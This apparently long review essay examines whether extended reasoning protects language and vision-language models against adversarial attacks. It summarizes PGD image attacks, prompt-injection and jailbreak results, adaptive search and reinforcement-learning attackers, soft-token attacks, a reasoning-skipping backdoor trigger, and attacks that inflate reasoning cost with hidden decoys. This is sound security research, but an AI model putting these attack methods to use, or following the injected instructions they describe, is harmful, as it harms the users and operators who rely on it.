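In the first white-box experiment, an image of baseball players contained a written insult and a refusal to answer. PGD altered the image by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat that text. McDonald and colleagues compared a plain request for a description with a prompt instructing the model not to let text in the image influence its answer. They measured robustness by the attacker's loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the attacker's text.

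The warning helped only the most robust model. After 300 steps, the attacker's loss on Delta2-LLaVA was 12.4 without the warning and 21.1 with it, while on FARE-LLaVA it was 7.0 without and 7.2 with. On the original LLaVA, the attack failed to produce the text without the warning but succeeded with it. These results come from two runs per setting. In those runs, McDonald and colleagues had written a correct description as the start of the model's answer, so the model only had to avoid adding the insult. Without that start, the warning had little effect.

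In the next experiment, McDonald and colleagues increased the amount of computation by lengthening the prompt, because these versions of LLaVA are not reasoning models. The model had to name the shape, color or texture of an object, while PGD altered the image to produce a wrong answer, such as "cube" for a soccer ball. The researchers added a correct description to the prompt, such as a sentence about a round soccer ball, told the model to trust the text over the image, and repeated the description up to five times. The table shows the average number of PGD steps the attack needed, over three questions about each of four images.

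| Model | Budget | No description | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 16/255 | No success in 100 steps | No success in 100 steps | No success in 100 steps |
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At 64/255, five copies made the attack on Delta2-LLaVA take about 2.5 times as many steps, but added only about one step for the original LLaVA. Successful perturbations against the original model resembled noise and left the ball round, while PGD had to make the ball look like a cube to succeed against Delta2-LLaVA, and the cube was more convincing when the prompt contained the description.

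The results for FARE-LLaVA support the hypothesis less clearly. McDonald and colleagues argue that the model benefits more at the smaller budget because those images are closer to its training data. The attack did take 8.4 more steps at 16/255, compared with 2.5 more at 64/255, but the proportional increases were similar, at 45% and 37%. The averages at 16/255 also have standard errors of about seven steps.

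These attacks compute the gradient through the entire model with the defensive text in the prompt, which earlier tests of reasoning often failed to do. McDonald and colleagues also measured each base model separately. But they stopped the attack after 100 steps, and a defense that increases the number of steps an attack needs from 25 to 63 only delays a white-box attacker.

The attack's steps may also have been too large. McDonald and colleagues used a PGD step size of 0.1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a budget of 16/255 would let each value move by 0.063 in either direction, so a single step could carry it across about four-fifths of its permitted range. An attack with more, smaller steps would show whether Delta2-LLaVA withstands that budget.

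### Adding a chain of thought

McDonald and colleagues returned to Attack-Bard to test actual chains of thought. Each model chose a label from a list, either immediately or after writing a description of the image. The three LLaVA models had 30 labels and two much larger models had 1,000, so the two groups' accuracies are not directly comparable.

| Model | Clean, direct answer | Clean, chain of thought | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, chain of thought |
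|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two large models gained 0.5 and 5.0 points on attacked images, so size alone did not make a chain of thought effective. McDonald and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit on attacked images only for the two adversarially trained models. On 200 images, however, the original LLaVA gained 13 correct answers, FARE-LLaVA 19 and Delta2-LLaVA 22. These differences are too small to show by themselves that robust models benefit more.

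The attack lowers FARE-LLaVA's accuracy by 5.5 points relative to clean images, with or without a chain of thought. For the original LLaVA, the loss grows from 31.5 points without a chain of thought to 37.5 with one, because the chain of thought helps more on clean images. Reasoning made these models better at recognizing images in general but did not reverse the attack's damage, and adversarial training let FARE-LLaVA keep the gain from reasoning under attack.

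McDonald and colleagues also tested a model trained specifically to reason, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. They extended its reasoning to thousands of tokens and averaged 30 runs on the same images. Longer reasoning helped substantially only after they adversarially fine-tuned the image encoder. In one example, the fine-tuned model mentioned a weevil's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning and named the insect correctly. The original model mentioned the snout four times, concluded it was missing and gave a wrong answer. Some versions of the fine-tuned model gained less from reasoning, apparently because adversarial training had already provided most of the available improvement.

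A model with a robust encoder is therefore the most promising case for reasoning as a defense against image attacks, but these experiments did not test a white-box attack on such a model while it produces a chain of thought. They used white-box attacks only with longer prompts and no chain of thought, and tested chains of thought only on images made to attack other models. Several image purifiers also seemed to improve a robust base model until Croce and colleagues attacked the purifier and the classifier together.

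### Turning reasoning on and off in 2026

By 2026 developers were publishing tests of the same model with and without reasoning. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes prompt injection tests of several models with "thinking" turned on or off. The tests cover coding, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

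| Model | Thinking | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 0.41% | 0.39% | 4.30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.29% | 6.04% | 1.01% |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate in four of the nine comparisons and raised it in five. Six of the differences are smaller than one percentage point, and the three large ones are not all in the same direction. For Opus 4.8, thinking cut the success rate by more than half in coding but almost doubled it in the browser. With thinking on, the number of coding scenarios with at least one successful attack fell from 38 to 23 out of 40, while the number of browser scenarios rose from 60 to 81 out of 129, so a few unusual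 scenarios don't explain the opposite effects.

These results show that reasoning can make a model considerably easier to attack, so they do not support a general rule that it protects against prompt injection. They are compatible with the earlier experiments, in which the benefit of reasoning depended on the task. The choice of attack may explain part of the difference in results, since prompts developed against a model with thinking off may fail when thinking is on, and vice versa.

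Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security, and it describes all three tests as adaptive. But in the coding test, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan first improved its attacks on an earlier set of models. Anthropic then transferred this attacker to the latest models and gave it 200 attempts on each of the same 40 scenarios. The success rates against new models may be low partly because the attacks were out of date. The comparison has a cleaner baseline than budget forcing, because a model that supports both settings can answer directly without an interruption. But two settings can't show how robustness changes as reasoning gets longer.

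Differences between models were often larger than the effect of thinking. With thinking on, browser attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. Separate safeguards that check incoming material and outgoing actions lowered the rate to 0.08% or less for every model in the table.

Repeated attempts also make attacks more likely to succeed against models that reason. Anthropic reports results for 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on several models. Every model was tested with reasoning turned on. The chance of success rose from 0.2% with one attempt to 2.0% with 15 against Opus 5, and from 3.1% to 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

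An older Anthropic model shows a much steeper increase. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking on show that an attacker had a 17.8% chance of succeeding on the first attempt when the model operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the chance was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. Testing only the coding environment, or allowing only one attempt in the screen setting, would have made the model look much more robust.

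## Evaluating a reasoning model against an adaptive attacker

The most informative attacks on image purifiers backpropagated through the entire defense. Most techniques for doing this don't work on a sampled chain of thought, so testers of reasoning models either use a rough approximation of the gradient or search without one.

### Why a chain of thought has no ordinary gradient

Let $x$ be the prompt, including the attacker's text, $c$ a chain of thought and $a^*$ the answer the attacker wants. The model samples a chain and then an answer, so the attacker's chance of success is an average over all possible chains:

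$$P(a^*\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(a^*\mid x,c).$$

A diffusion purifier is random too, but once the tester fixes its random draws, a small change to a pixel slightly changes the purified image. Fixing the draws in a language model doesn't give the tester a useful gradient, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves every sampled token the same. The gradient is then zero, as it is for rounding. When one token does change, everything the model writes after it may change.

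The tester can instead differentiate the probabilities of the tokens. If $v$ is the attacker's text in numerical form, then

$$\nabla_v P(a^*\mid v)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\nabla_v P(a^*\mid v,c)+P(a^*\mid v,c)\,\nabla_v\log P(c\mid v)\big].$$

The term $\nabla_v P(a^*\mid v,c)$ describes how the attacker's text affects the answer when the chain stays the same. The rest of the gradient describes how the text changes which chains the model writes, and this probably matters more because the answer depends heavily on the chain. For example, the model will hardly ever answer 42 after a chain that calculates 72 × 77 as 5,544, but it nearly always will after a chain that ends with the conclusion that the user wants 42.

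This part is also harder to estimate. Each sampled chain is weighted by $P(a^*\mid v,c)$, so chains that lead to the right answer contribute almost nothing. If one chain in 10,000 leads to the attacker's answer, a sample of 100 chains will include no such chain 99% of the time. Averaging over random draws, which worked against randomized image defenses, then gives the attacker almost no information.

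### Soft tokens

The soft-token attack that Zaremba and colleagues ran on OpenAI's o1 models is the closest counterpart to a gradient attack on an image defense. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. The attack inserts embeddings whose values need not match any real token, so gradient descent can adjust them much as it adjusts pixels.

Zaremba and colleagues recorded chains of thought $c_i$ on a set of training problems $x_i$, using various amounts of reasoning. They then looked for soft tokens $V$ that maximize

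$$\sum_i \Big[\log P(c_i\mid x_i,V)+\log P(a_i^*\mid x_i,V,c_i)\Big].$$

The objective rewarded soft tokens that kept the recorded reasoning likely and made the wrong answer likely after it. In the final test, the model wrote new reasoning chains for new problems, so any success showed that the attack worked beyond the recorded reasoning used to optimize it.

The soft-token attack computes an exact gradient, but for a substitute objective that holds the recorded reasoning chain fixed. BPDA, which replaces part of an image defense with a differentiable stand-in, approximates the gradient of the right objective. The soft-token attack resembles the attack on closed-loop control in which Croce and colleagues treated the defense's final offsets as constants. Because the chain is fixed, the attack may have to make the model contradict its own reasoning at the end, and the objective doesn't reward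 finding a different chain that leads to the wrong answer. Lee and Kim's shortened denoising chains, by contrast, did reflect how the purifier's intermediate steps respond to a change in the input.

The soft tokens also grew during optimization to more than 1,000 times the length of normal embeddings. With no limit on length, adding more soft tokens soon brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. This is expected for an unlimited attacker, but it is little evidence about attacks made of ordinary text. Zaremba and colleagues therefore tried a capped version that shrank the soft tokens back to the average length of a normal embedding every few steps.

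More reasoning lowered the attack's success rate on nearly all the arithmetic tasks. It also helped against the capped version of the attack on multiplication problems, but attacks with enough soft tokens still worked well at every amount of reasoning tested. The model had the most trouble resisting the attack when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

Zaremba and colleagues were less confident that the capped attack was at full strength, because the cap made optimization harder. They suggest that soft tokens might give an upper bound on an attacker's success, since ordinary users can't insert arbitrary embeddings. The bound would hold only if the optimization found the best soft tokens. The attack also had to find soft tokens that worked across many problems, while a real attacker could tailor an attack to a single problem.

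### Text purifiers without an adaptive test

The methods from image research fit text purifiers better than they fit a chain of thought. However, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveyed the literature up to May 2026 and found no adaptive attack through any of three purifiers for text classifiers. The first, a mask-and-fill purifier, hides some of the words and has a language model fill the gaps. The second, MaskPure, does this repeatedly with random choices of words. The third, DiffuseDef, adds noise to the classifier's internal features, removes it over several steps and averages the results. CoDefend, a purifier for models that read both images and text, also lacked such a test.

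DiffuseDef works on continuous values, so a tester could send gradients through its denoising steps and average over the noise, as with DiffPure. The other two text purifiers replace whole words, so a tester would need an approximate gradient or a search. No one has yet run these attacks, so the reported accuracies may be far too high.

### Four kinds of attacker against twelve defenses

Without a gradient, an attacker can still propose inputs, score the results, keep the best ones and revise them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, built four kinds of attack around this loop:

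- A gradient-based attack uses embeddings to estimate which tokens to swap. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable for text and used one against a single defense.
- A reinforcement learning attack trains a language model to write attacks. In each session, the attacker makes five attempts at one task and sees the defended system's output and a score after each. It runs 32 sessions per task and learns from the scores.
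- A search attack keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model improve them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. A separate model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because a bare success or failure doesn't show which failed attempts came close.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Of the twelve defenses, three change the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four are detectors, and two rely on a hidden check. Nasr and colleagues tested many of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email and reads material that contains an attacker's instructions. The table shows attack success rates for seven defenses, first under the benchmark's fixed attack and then under the search attack.

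| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
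| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defenses did no better. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2%, while attacks found by search had one of 96%. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which optimizes a protective prompt, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, and in every case tried against StruQ, another training method. Against Data Sentinel, which checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key, the attacker could redirect the system to a different task about as well as with no defense.

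The row without a defense is the most important one in the table for reasoning models. GPT-5 Mini is a reasoning model, and the fixed attack never succeeded against it, but search succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios. Successful searches took a median of 58 queries, so the limit of 25 attempts in Zaremba and colleagues' experiments may have been too low, although the tasks were different.

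Some defenses did lower the attack's success rate against GPT-5 Mini, for instance from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would overcome these defenses, but they didn't test this. PIGuard partially resisted the attack, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

Knowing the defense helped the attacker. Against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B as the base model, search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about the defense and 95% of the time when the attacker had full details.

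The human contest included Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking. Across five scenarios with no added defense, submissions succeeded more often against the thinking version in three and less often in two. In one scenario, the success rate was 12.8% with thinking and 2.9% without; in another, it was 10.7% with thinking and 28.8% without. These comparisons are weak because different people may have attacked each version, and because many contestants continued after they had succeeded, since shorter attacks earned more.

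### Attackers that spend compute on reasoning

If a defender can buy robustness with inference-time compute, an attacker can spend compute too. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, built a jailbreak attack that reasons about its own failures. It scores each attempt by the target's loss,

$$-\log P(\text{a fixed opening that agrees to the request}\mid \text{prompt}),$$

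which shows progress even when the target still refuses. One language model writes prompts, another explains why some had a lower loss than others, and a third revises the strategy. The attack keeps the best strategies and returns to an earlier one if the new ones are worse. It needs only the values of the loss, not its gradient. For each harmful request, it uses 240 full queries to the target and 1,920 further loss calculations.

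The extra computation largely made up for a weak attacking model. With Vicuna-13B as the attacker and Llama-3-8B as the target, the new method succeeded on 64% of 50 requests. PAIR, an earlier method in which a language model revises its prompts without seeing the loss, succeeded on 20%, and reached 66% only with Mixtral, a much stronger attacker. Extra iterations also helped more when the attacker could see the loss. Against Llama-2-7B, 37% of the new method's successes came after the third iteration, compared with 11% of PAIR's.

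OpenAI doesn't expose o1-preview's loss, so Sabbaghi and colleagues optimized the average loss of three open models and sent o1-preview all the prompts from the search. The attack succeeded on 56% of the requests, compared with 16% for PAIR. When they sent only the best prompt from a search on one open model, it succeeded on 10% to 14%.

The 56% came from a transfer attack whose loss contained no information about o1-preview's chain of thought, so an attack built on o1-preview itself might do better. The result shows that the model was much easier to jailbreak than PAIR's results had suggested. Sabbaghi and colleagues didn't vary how long o1-preview reasoned, so their result doesn't show whether more reasoning would have helped.

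### Training attackers against reasoning models in 2026

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness as the gradient estimate described earlier, because it learns nothing when every attempt fails. The usual method compares a group of $K$ attacks on the same task and reinforces the successful ones. If each attack succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

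$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

This is about 28% with $K=16$ and $s=2\%$. When $s$ is near zero, the attacker has nothing to learn from, and the tester records a success rate of 0%.

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker with four billion parameters against two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. Two existing reinforcement learning methods had a 0% success rate on AgentDyn, a prompt injection benchmark with 560 test cases. Yin and colleagues then trained the attacker on models that were progressively harder to attack: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna and finally GPT-5.6-Terra. With ten attempts per case, the final attacker succeeded on 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

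The middle step, training on Luna, was essential. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After further training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, which was enough for it to start learning. A tester who used only the standard methods would have concluded that both models completely resisted a trained adaptive attacker.

Yin and colleagues also ran the trained attacker against Terra at different reasoning efforts. It succeeded on 48.4% of cases at low effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high. Success fell as reasoning effort rose, but the main experiments used medium effort and they didn't retrain the attacker for the other settings. The drop from medium to high is about eight cases, and part of it may come from this mismatch. Changing the reasoning effort shifted the success rate by about five points, compared with 45 points for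 changing the attacker's training.

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained a separate attacker for each of five open reasoning models. Against undefended models, the attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time at both prompt injection and jailbreaks. They also compared two ways of training a model to treat an attacked prompt like the clean one. One trains the model's written output, including its reasoning, and the other trains its internal activations just before the reasoning begins.

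On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed injection attacks on one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% of the time against activation training. The order reversed on a different benchmark with trained attackers, which succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% of the time against activation training. A developer who tests only with fixed attacks can therefore misjudge which of two defenses is better.

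One reasoning-based defense has resisted adaptive attacks better so far. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the strongest of six adaptive black-box attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 5.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Successful attacks on the Qwen version took a median of 19 iterations, compared with 11 for MetaSecAlign. The defense also trains the model on many successful attacks, so these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. An attacker trained in stages, like the one Yin and colleagues used, would be a harder test.

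### A protocol for testing reasoning as a defense

A test of whether longer reasoning protects a model should vary the amount of reasoning and keep the threat model fixed. The tester needs to state which part of the input the attacker writes, what the attacker sees after each attempt, how many attempts are available and what counts as success. A goal that a program can check, such as getting the model to email the attacker's address, avoids the ambiguity that made the tests with harmful requests hard to interpret.

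The baseline should be the same model with as little reasoning as it was built to support. In *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for attacking models that act in the physical world, fixed prompt injections succeeded against Qwen3.5-9B 54.6% of the time with reasoning off, 66.8% at the medium setting and 66.5% at the high one. A tester who compared only medium and high would have missed the 12-point increase in attack success. Outputs at those two settings were also nearly the same length, averaging 1,958 and 2,080 tokens, so testers should report the number of tokens used as well as the name of the setting.

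The tester should then optimize a separate attack at each reasoning level. Yin and colleagues' results on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 show how much weaker a transferred attack can be. Their attacker succeeded on 35.5% of cases when transferred from GPT-5.6-Terra and on 82.3% after further training on the new target. The gap may be smaller between two reasoning levels of one model, which are more alike than two different models, but the tester has to retrain the attack to find out. Running every finished attack at every level takes little extra work and catches cases where an attack optimized at another level works better.

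As with DiffPure, the tester should rerun each finished attack many times. Each run should use a new chain of thought, and the tester should report both the average success rate per run and the chance that at least one of several tries succeeds.

Attack effort is harder to define. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count the arithmetic operations an attack needs, at about $2NL$ to run a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens, and plot the success rate against this count. A gradient-based jailbreak on Qwen2.5 needed 20 times as many operations to succeed on half the requests for the 7-billion-parameter model as for the 0.5-billion one. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack also takes about 14 times as many operations. Most of the increase probably comes from the model's size rather than greater resistance.

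Longer reasoning would distort the measured computation in the same way. Suppose a model's chains grow from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, and the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of success grows from 20 to 40. The attack now makes the model write eight times as many tokens, 160,000 instead of 20,000. Longer chains account for a factor of four, which also applies to every ordinary query the defender serves. Only the doubling in attempts reflects greater resistance. In a real prompt injection, the victim pays for the agent's reasoning, so the attacker may pay for none of it. Testers should therefore report attempts and computation separately, along with the computation used to train the attacker, which can be spread over many targets.

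Researchers disagree about how much credit a defense deserves for increasing the resources an attack requires. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defense can protect a system either by making attacks fail or by making them require a lot of resources. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample compute and don't count a defense as secure if an attacker can break it with a day on a GPU cluster. Testers can address both views by plotting the attack success rate against the number of reasoning tokens, with one curve for each attack budget, and raising the budget until the curves stop changing.

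Curves can also flatten because the attack is stuck. Nasr and colleagues' search usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries. In 29 scenarios that both the search and human contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in all of them.

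## Testing attacks on the amount of reasoning

A tester can ask a reasoning model for more or less effort, but the model still reasons longer on some inputs than on others. An attacker who writes part of the input can therefore try to change how much the model reasons. Every system that adjusts its computation to its input has this weakness, which researchers first studied in networks designed to save computation.

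### Early exits and sponge inputs

An early-exit network has several small classifiers attached at different depths. If one classifier's confidence is high enough, the network returns that classifier's prediction and skips the remaining layers. Easy images exit early, so the average image takes much less computation than a full pass.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, introduced DeepSloth, an attack that keeps images from exiting early. They first tried existing PGD attacks, which often made the networks faster. Those attacks aim for a wrong label, and a classifier that gives a wrong label with 95% confidence still ends the computation. DeepSloth instead pushes every early classifier toward giving all classes the same probability. If $F_i$ is the output at exit $i$, $K$ is the number of exits and $u$ is the uniform distribution, the attack looks for

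$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i<K} L\big(F_i(x+\delta),\,u\big).$$

With ten classes, each class then gets about 10%, which is too low to trigger an exit.

Hong and colleagues scored each network on its use of early exits, from 0 if it never uses them to nearly 1 if most images exit almost immediately. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), DeepSloth lowered one network's score from 0.77 to 0.01 and its accuracy from 88% to 13%. A variant that slightly favored the correct label brought the score to 0.02 while keeping accuracy at 81%, so most users would still get the right answer but would wait longer for it.

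Adversarial training on PGD images raised the score under DeepSloth to 0.33 but lowered it on clean images from 0.77 to 0.61. The defended network was harder to slow down partly because it already saved less computation on clean images.

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) attacks the energy use and speed of ordinary networks. In a language model, the amount of computation depends on the number of tokens in its input and output. One wrong letter in a 16-letter word can split it into seven tokens instead of four. An ordinary image network always runs the same layers, but some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. The attack on image networks therefore increases the number of nonzero activations.

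Their black-box attack starts with random inputs, keeps the 10% that use the most energy or time, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. The white-box version, which estimates energy use from the network's internals, raised one translation model's energy use about 31-fold without lengthening the input. With 50-character inputs, the black-box attack raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and the service returned translations thousands of characters long. The effect on image networks was smaller because their output size is fixed.

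### Shortening the reasoning

If longer reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to make it reason less. Zaremba and colleagues tested a "think less" attack on OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, basing it on a prompt that human red-teamers had found. They used it in a many-shot attack with 64 examples, which is enough to defeat these models when they reason little. They then compared it with an ordinary many-shot attack at the same requested effort.

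The "think less" attack was much more successful against o1-mini than the ordinary attack, but had a weaker effect on o1-preview. It also reduced o1-mini's computation far more than o1-preview's. This suggests that shorter reasoning caused the extra successes, although the attack also changed the text the models read. A tester could separate the two effects by forcing the model to reason for its usual length under the same attack. Zaremba and colleagues add that a different prompt might work better on o1-preview.

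They also checked whether shorter reasoning explained the success of their other attacks. In most cases the amount of computation barely changed, and in some it increased.

An attacker who can tamper with the model has a more reliable method. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) describes a backdoor for open models that makes them answer without reasoning when a trigger appears in the input. The models reason normally on other inputs, so a user who downloads one may not notice the backdoor. *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack in which an input leaves DeepSeek-R1 unable to produce a final answer. This makes the model useless for the task but doesn't get it to follow a forbidden instruction.

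### Loops and distractions

A model can also be more vulnerable when its reasoning is very long. Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a median amount, at every requested effort level except the lowest. In the longest cases, the model seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops. The researchers suggest that attackers could cause this deliberately, which they call "nerd sniping". Their automated attacker sometimes found such a distraction by itself.

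This result is compatible with their main finding that attacks succeed less often on average when models reason more. The main finding compares effort levels, averaging over many inputs, while the "nerd sniping" result compares different inputs at the same effort level. The invented numbers below show why we can't tell from either result how extra reasoning affects a particular input. In both scenarios, 5% of inputs are hard and produce the longest reasoning.

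| Attack success | Ordinary inputs | Hard inputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A, low effort | 20% | 60% | 22.0% |
| Scenario A, high effort | 5% | 40% | 6.75% |
| Scenario B, low effort | 20% | 30% | 20.5% |
| Scenario B, high effort | 5% | 40% | 6.75% |

At high effort, a tester measures the same attack success rates in both scenarios, 40% when reasoning is longest and 5% when it is typical. But extra reasoning makes the hard inputs safer in scenario A and more dangerous in scenario B, even though the average success rate falls in both.

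The correlation that Zaremba and colleagues found may therefore reflect harder inputs rather than harm from long reasoning. To find out, a tester has to vary the amount of reasoning on the same input, for example by stopping the model at several randomly chosen points and asking for an answer. Comparing chains of different lengths that the model produced on its own for one prompt gives weaker evidence, because a chain may have grown long after the model went wrong.

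Earlier research gives reason to expect both effects. According to *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026), models reason longer without making progress when the input question lacks a necessary premise. Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy when the input contains distractions or misleading correlations.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, tested deliberate distraction by inserting an unrelated task, such as a competition mathematics problem, into the user's prompt with an instruction to give it priority. The model could not follow both this instruction and its original one. For comparison, they ran ordinary prompt injections that contained no reasoning problem. The table shows accuracy on the original task and the average number of tokens in the reasoning and answer combined.

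| Model and task | No attack | Mathematics problem | Ordinary injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, general knowledge | 89.2%, 941 tokens | Under 1%, 4,928 | Under 1%, 542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, tool use | 49.8%, 347 | 22.3%, 3,343 | 46.2%, 533 |
| Qwen-3-8B, general knowledge | 84.0%, 1,790 | 3.5%, 3,090 | 1.6%, 927 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general knowledge | 99.0%, 887 | 88.2%, 845 | 88.9%, 708 |

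On the general knowledge questions, the attack could work without long reasoning. Ordinary injections did about as much damage as the mathematics problem, and the models wrote fewer tokens than usual in response to them. But in the tool-use test, the mathematics problem lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 27.5 points, compared with 3.6 for ordinary injections. The mathematics problem itself therefore did harm in that test, either by using up the model's reasoning or by making the injected instruction more persuasive.

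Zhang and colleagues also trained models on synthetic examples of such attacks, which raised robustness to difficult distractors by more than 50 points. Their defense teaches the model to ignore the unrelated task and doesn't limit how long it reasons.

### Raising the cost without changing the answer

An attacker may also want the model to answer correctly, so that nobody looks for the reason it took so long. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, consider an application that reads web pages or code an attacker can edit. The user sees a normal answer, while the application's operator pays for the extra reasoning. If $q$ is the user's question, $z$ the altered material and $R(q,z)$ the number of reasoning tokens, the attacker looks for

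$$\max_{z}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(q,z)\big]\quad\text{while the answer stays about the same.}$$

The attack hides a decoy problem in the material. Kumar and colleagues suggest that tasks with many small, checkable steps make the best decoys because they give a model more opportunities to find mistakes and go back. Such tasks can produce more reasoning than problems that people find harder. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The attack needs no gradient. It can use a language model to propose variations and keep those that produce the most reasoning, averaged over several runs.

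The table shows some of their results. The first five rows use general-purpose decoys that do not depend on the surrounding text. The mysteries are short stories that require several steps of inference. The two coding agents read decoys hidden in instruction files called skills.

| System and task | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Correct, normal | Correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
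| o1, SQuAD questions | 160 | 7,440 | 100% | 100% |
| o1, FreshQA questions | 570 | 7,150 | 91% | 95% |
| o1, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 74% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, murder mysteries | 380 | 710 | 58% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7, murder mysteries | 670 | 1,810 | 80% | 66% |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 9,175 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 622 | 100% | 100% |

The largest increase, 46-fold, is for o1 on SQuAD, where it normally reasons very little. In all three o1 rows, the decoy added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens, so the ratio depends mostly on how much reasoning the original question needed. Testers should report the added tokens as well as the ratio. Counting only reasoning tokens can also miss part of the added computation. Under the skill attack, coding agents wrote extra files to solve the decoys, which increased Claude Code's output from 2,495 to 10,545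 tokens.

The attack sometimes also reduced accuracy. Claude 3.7's accuracy fell by 14 points on the murder mysteries.

Kumar and colleagues compared two pairs of older and newer models, and in both the newer model reasoned more under attack. o3-mini used about 2,200 tokens and GPT-5 used 3,600, while Claude 3.7 used 1,710 and Claude Fable 5 used 3,900. Without an attack, o3-mini and GPT-5 used the same number of tokens on the FreshQA questions, so GPT-5's higher figure is not simply because it reasons longer on every question.

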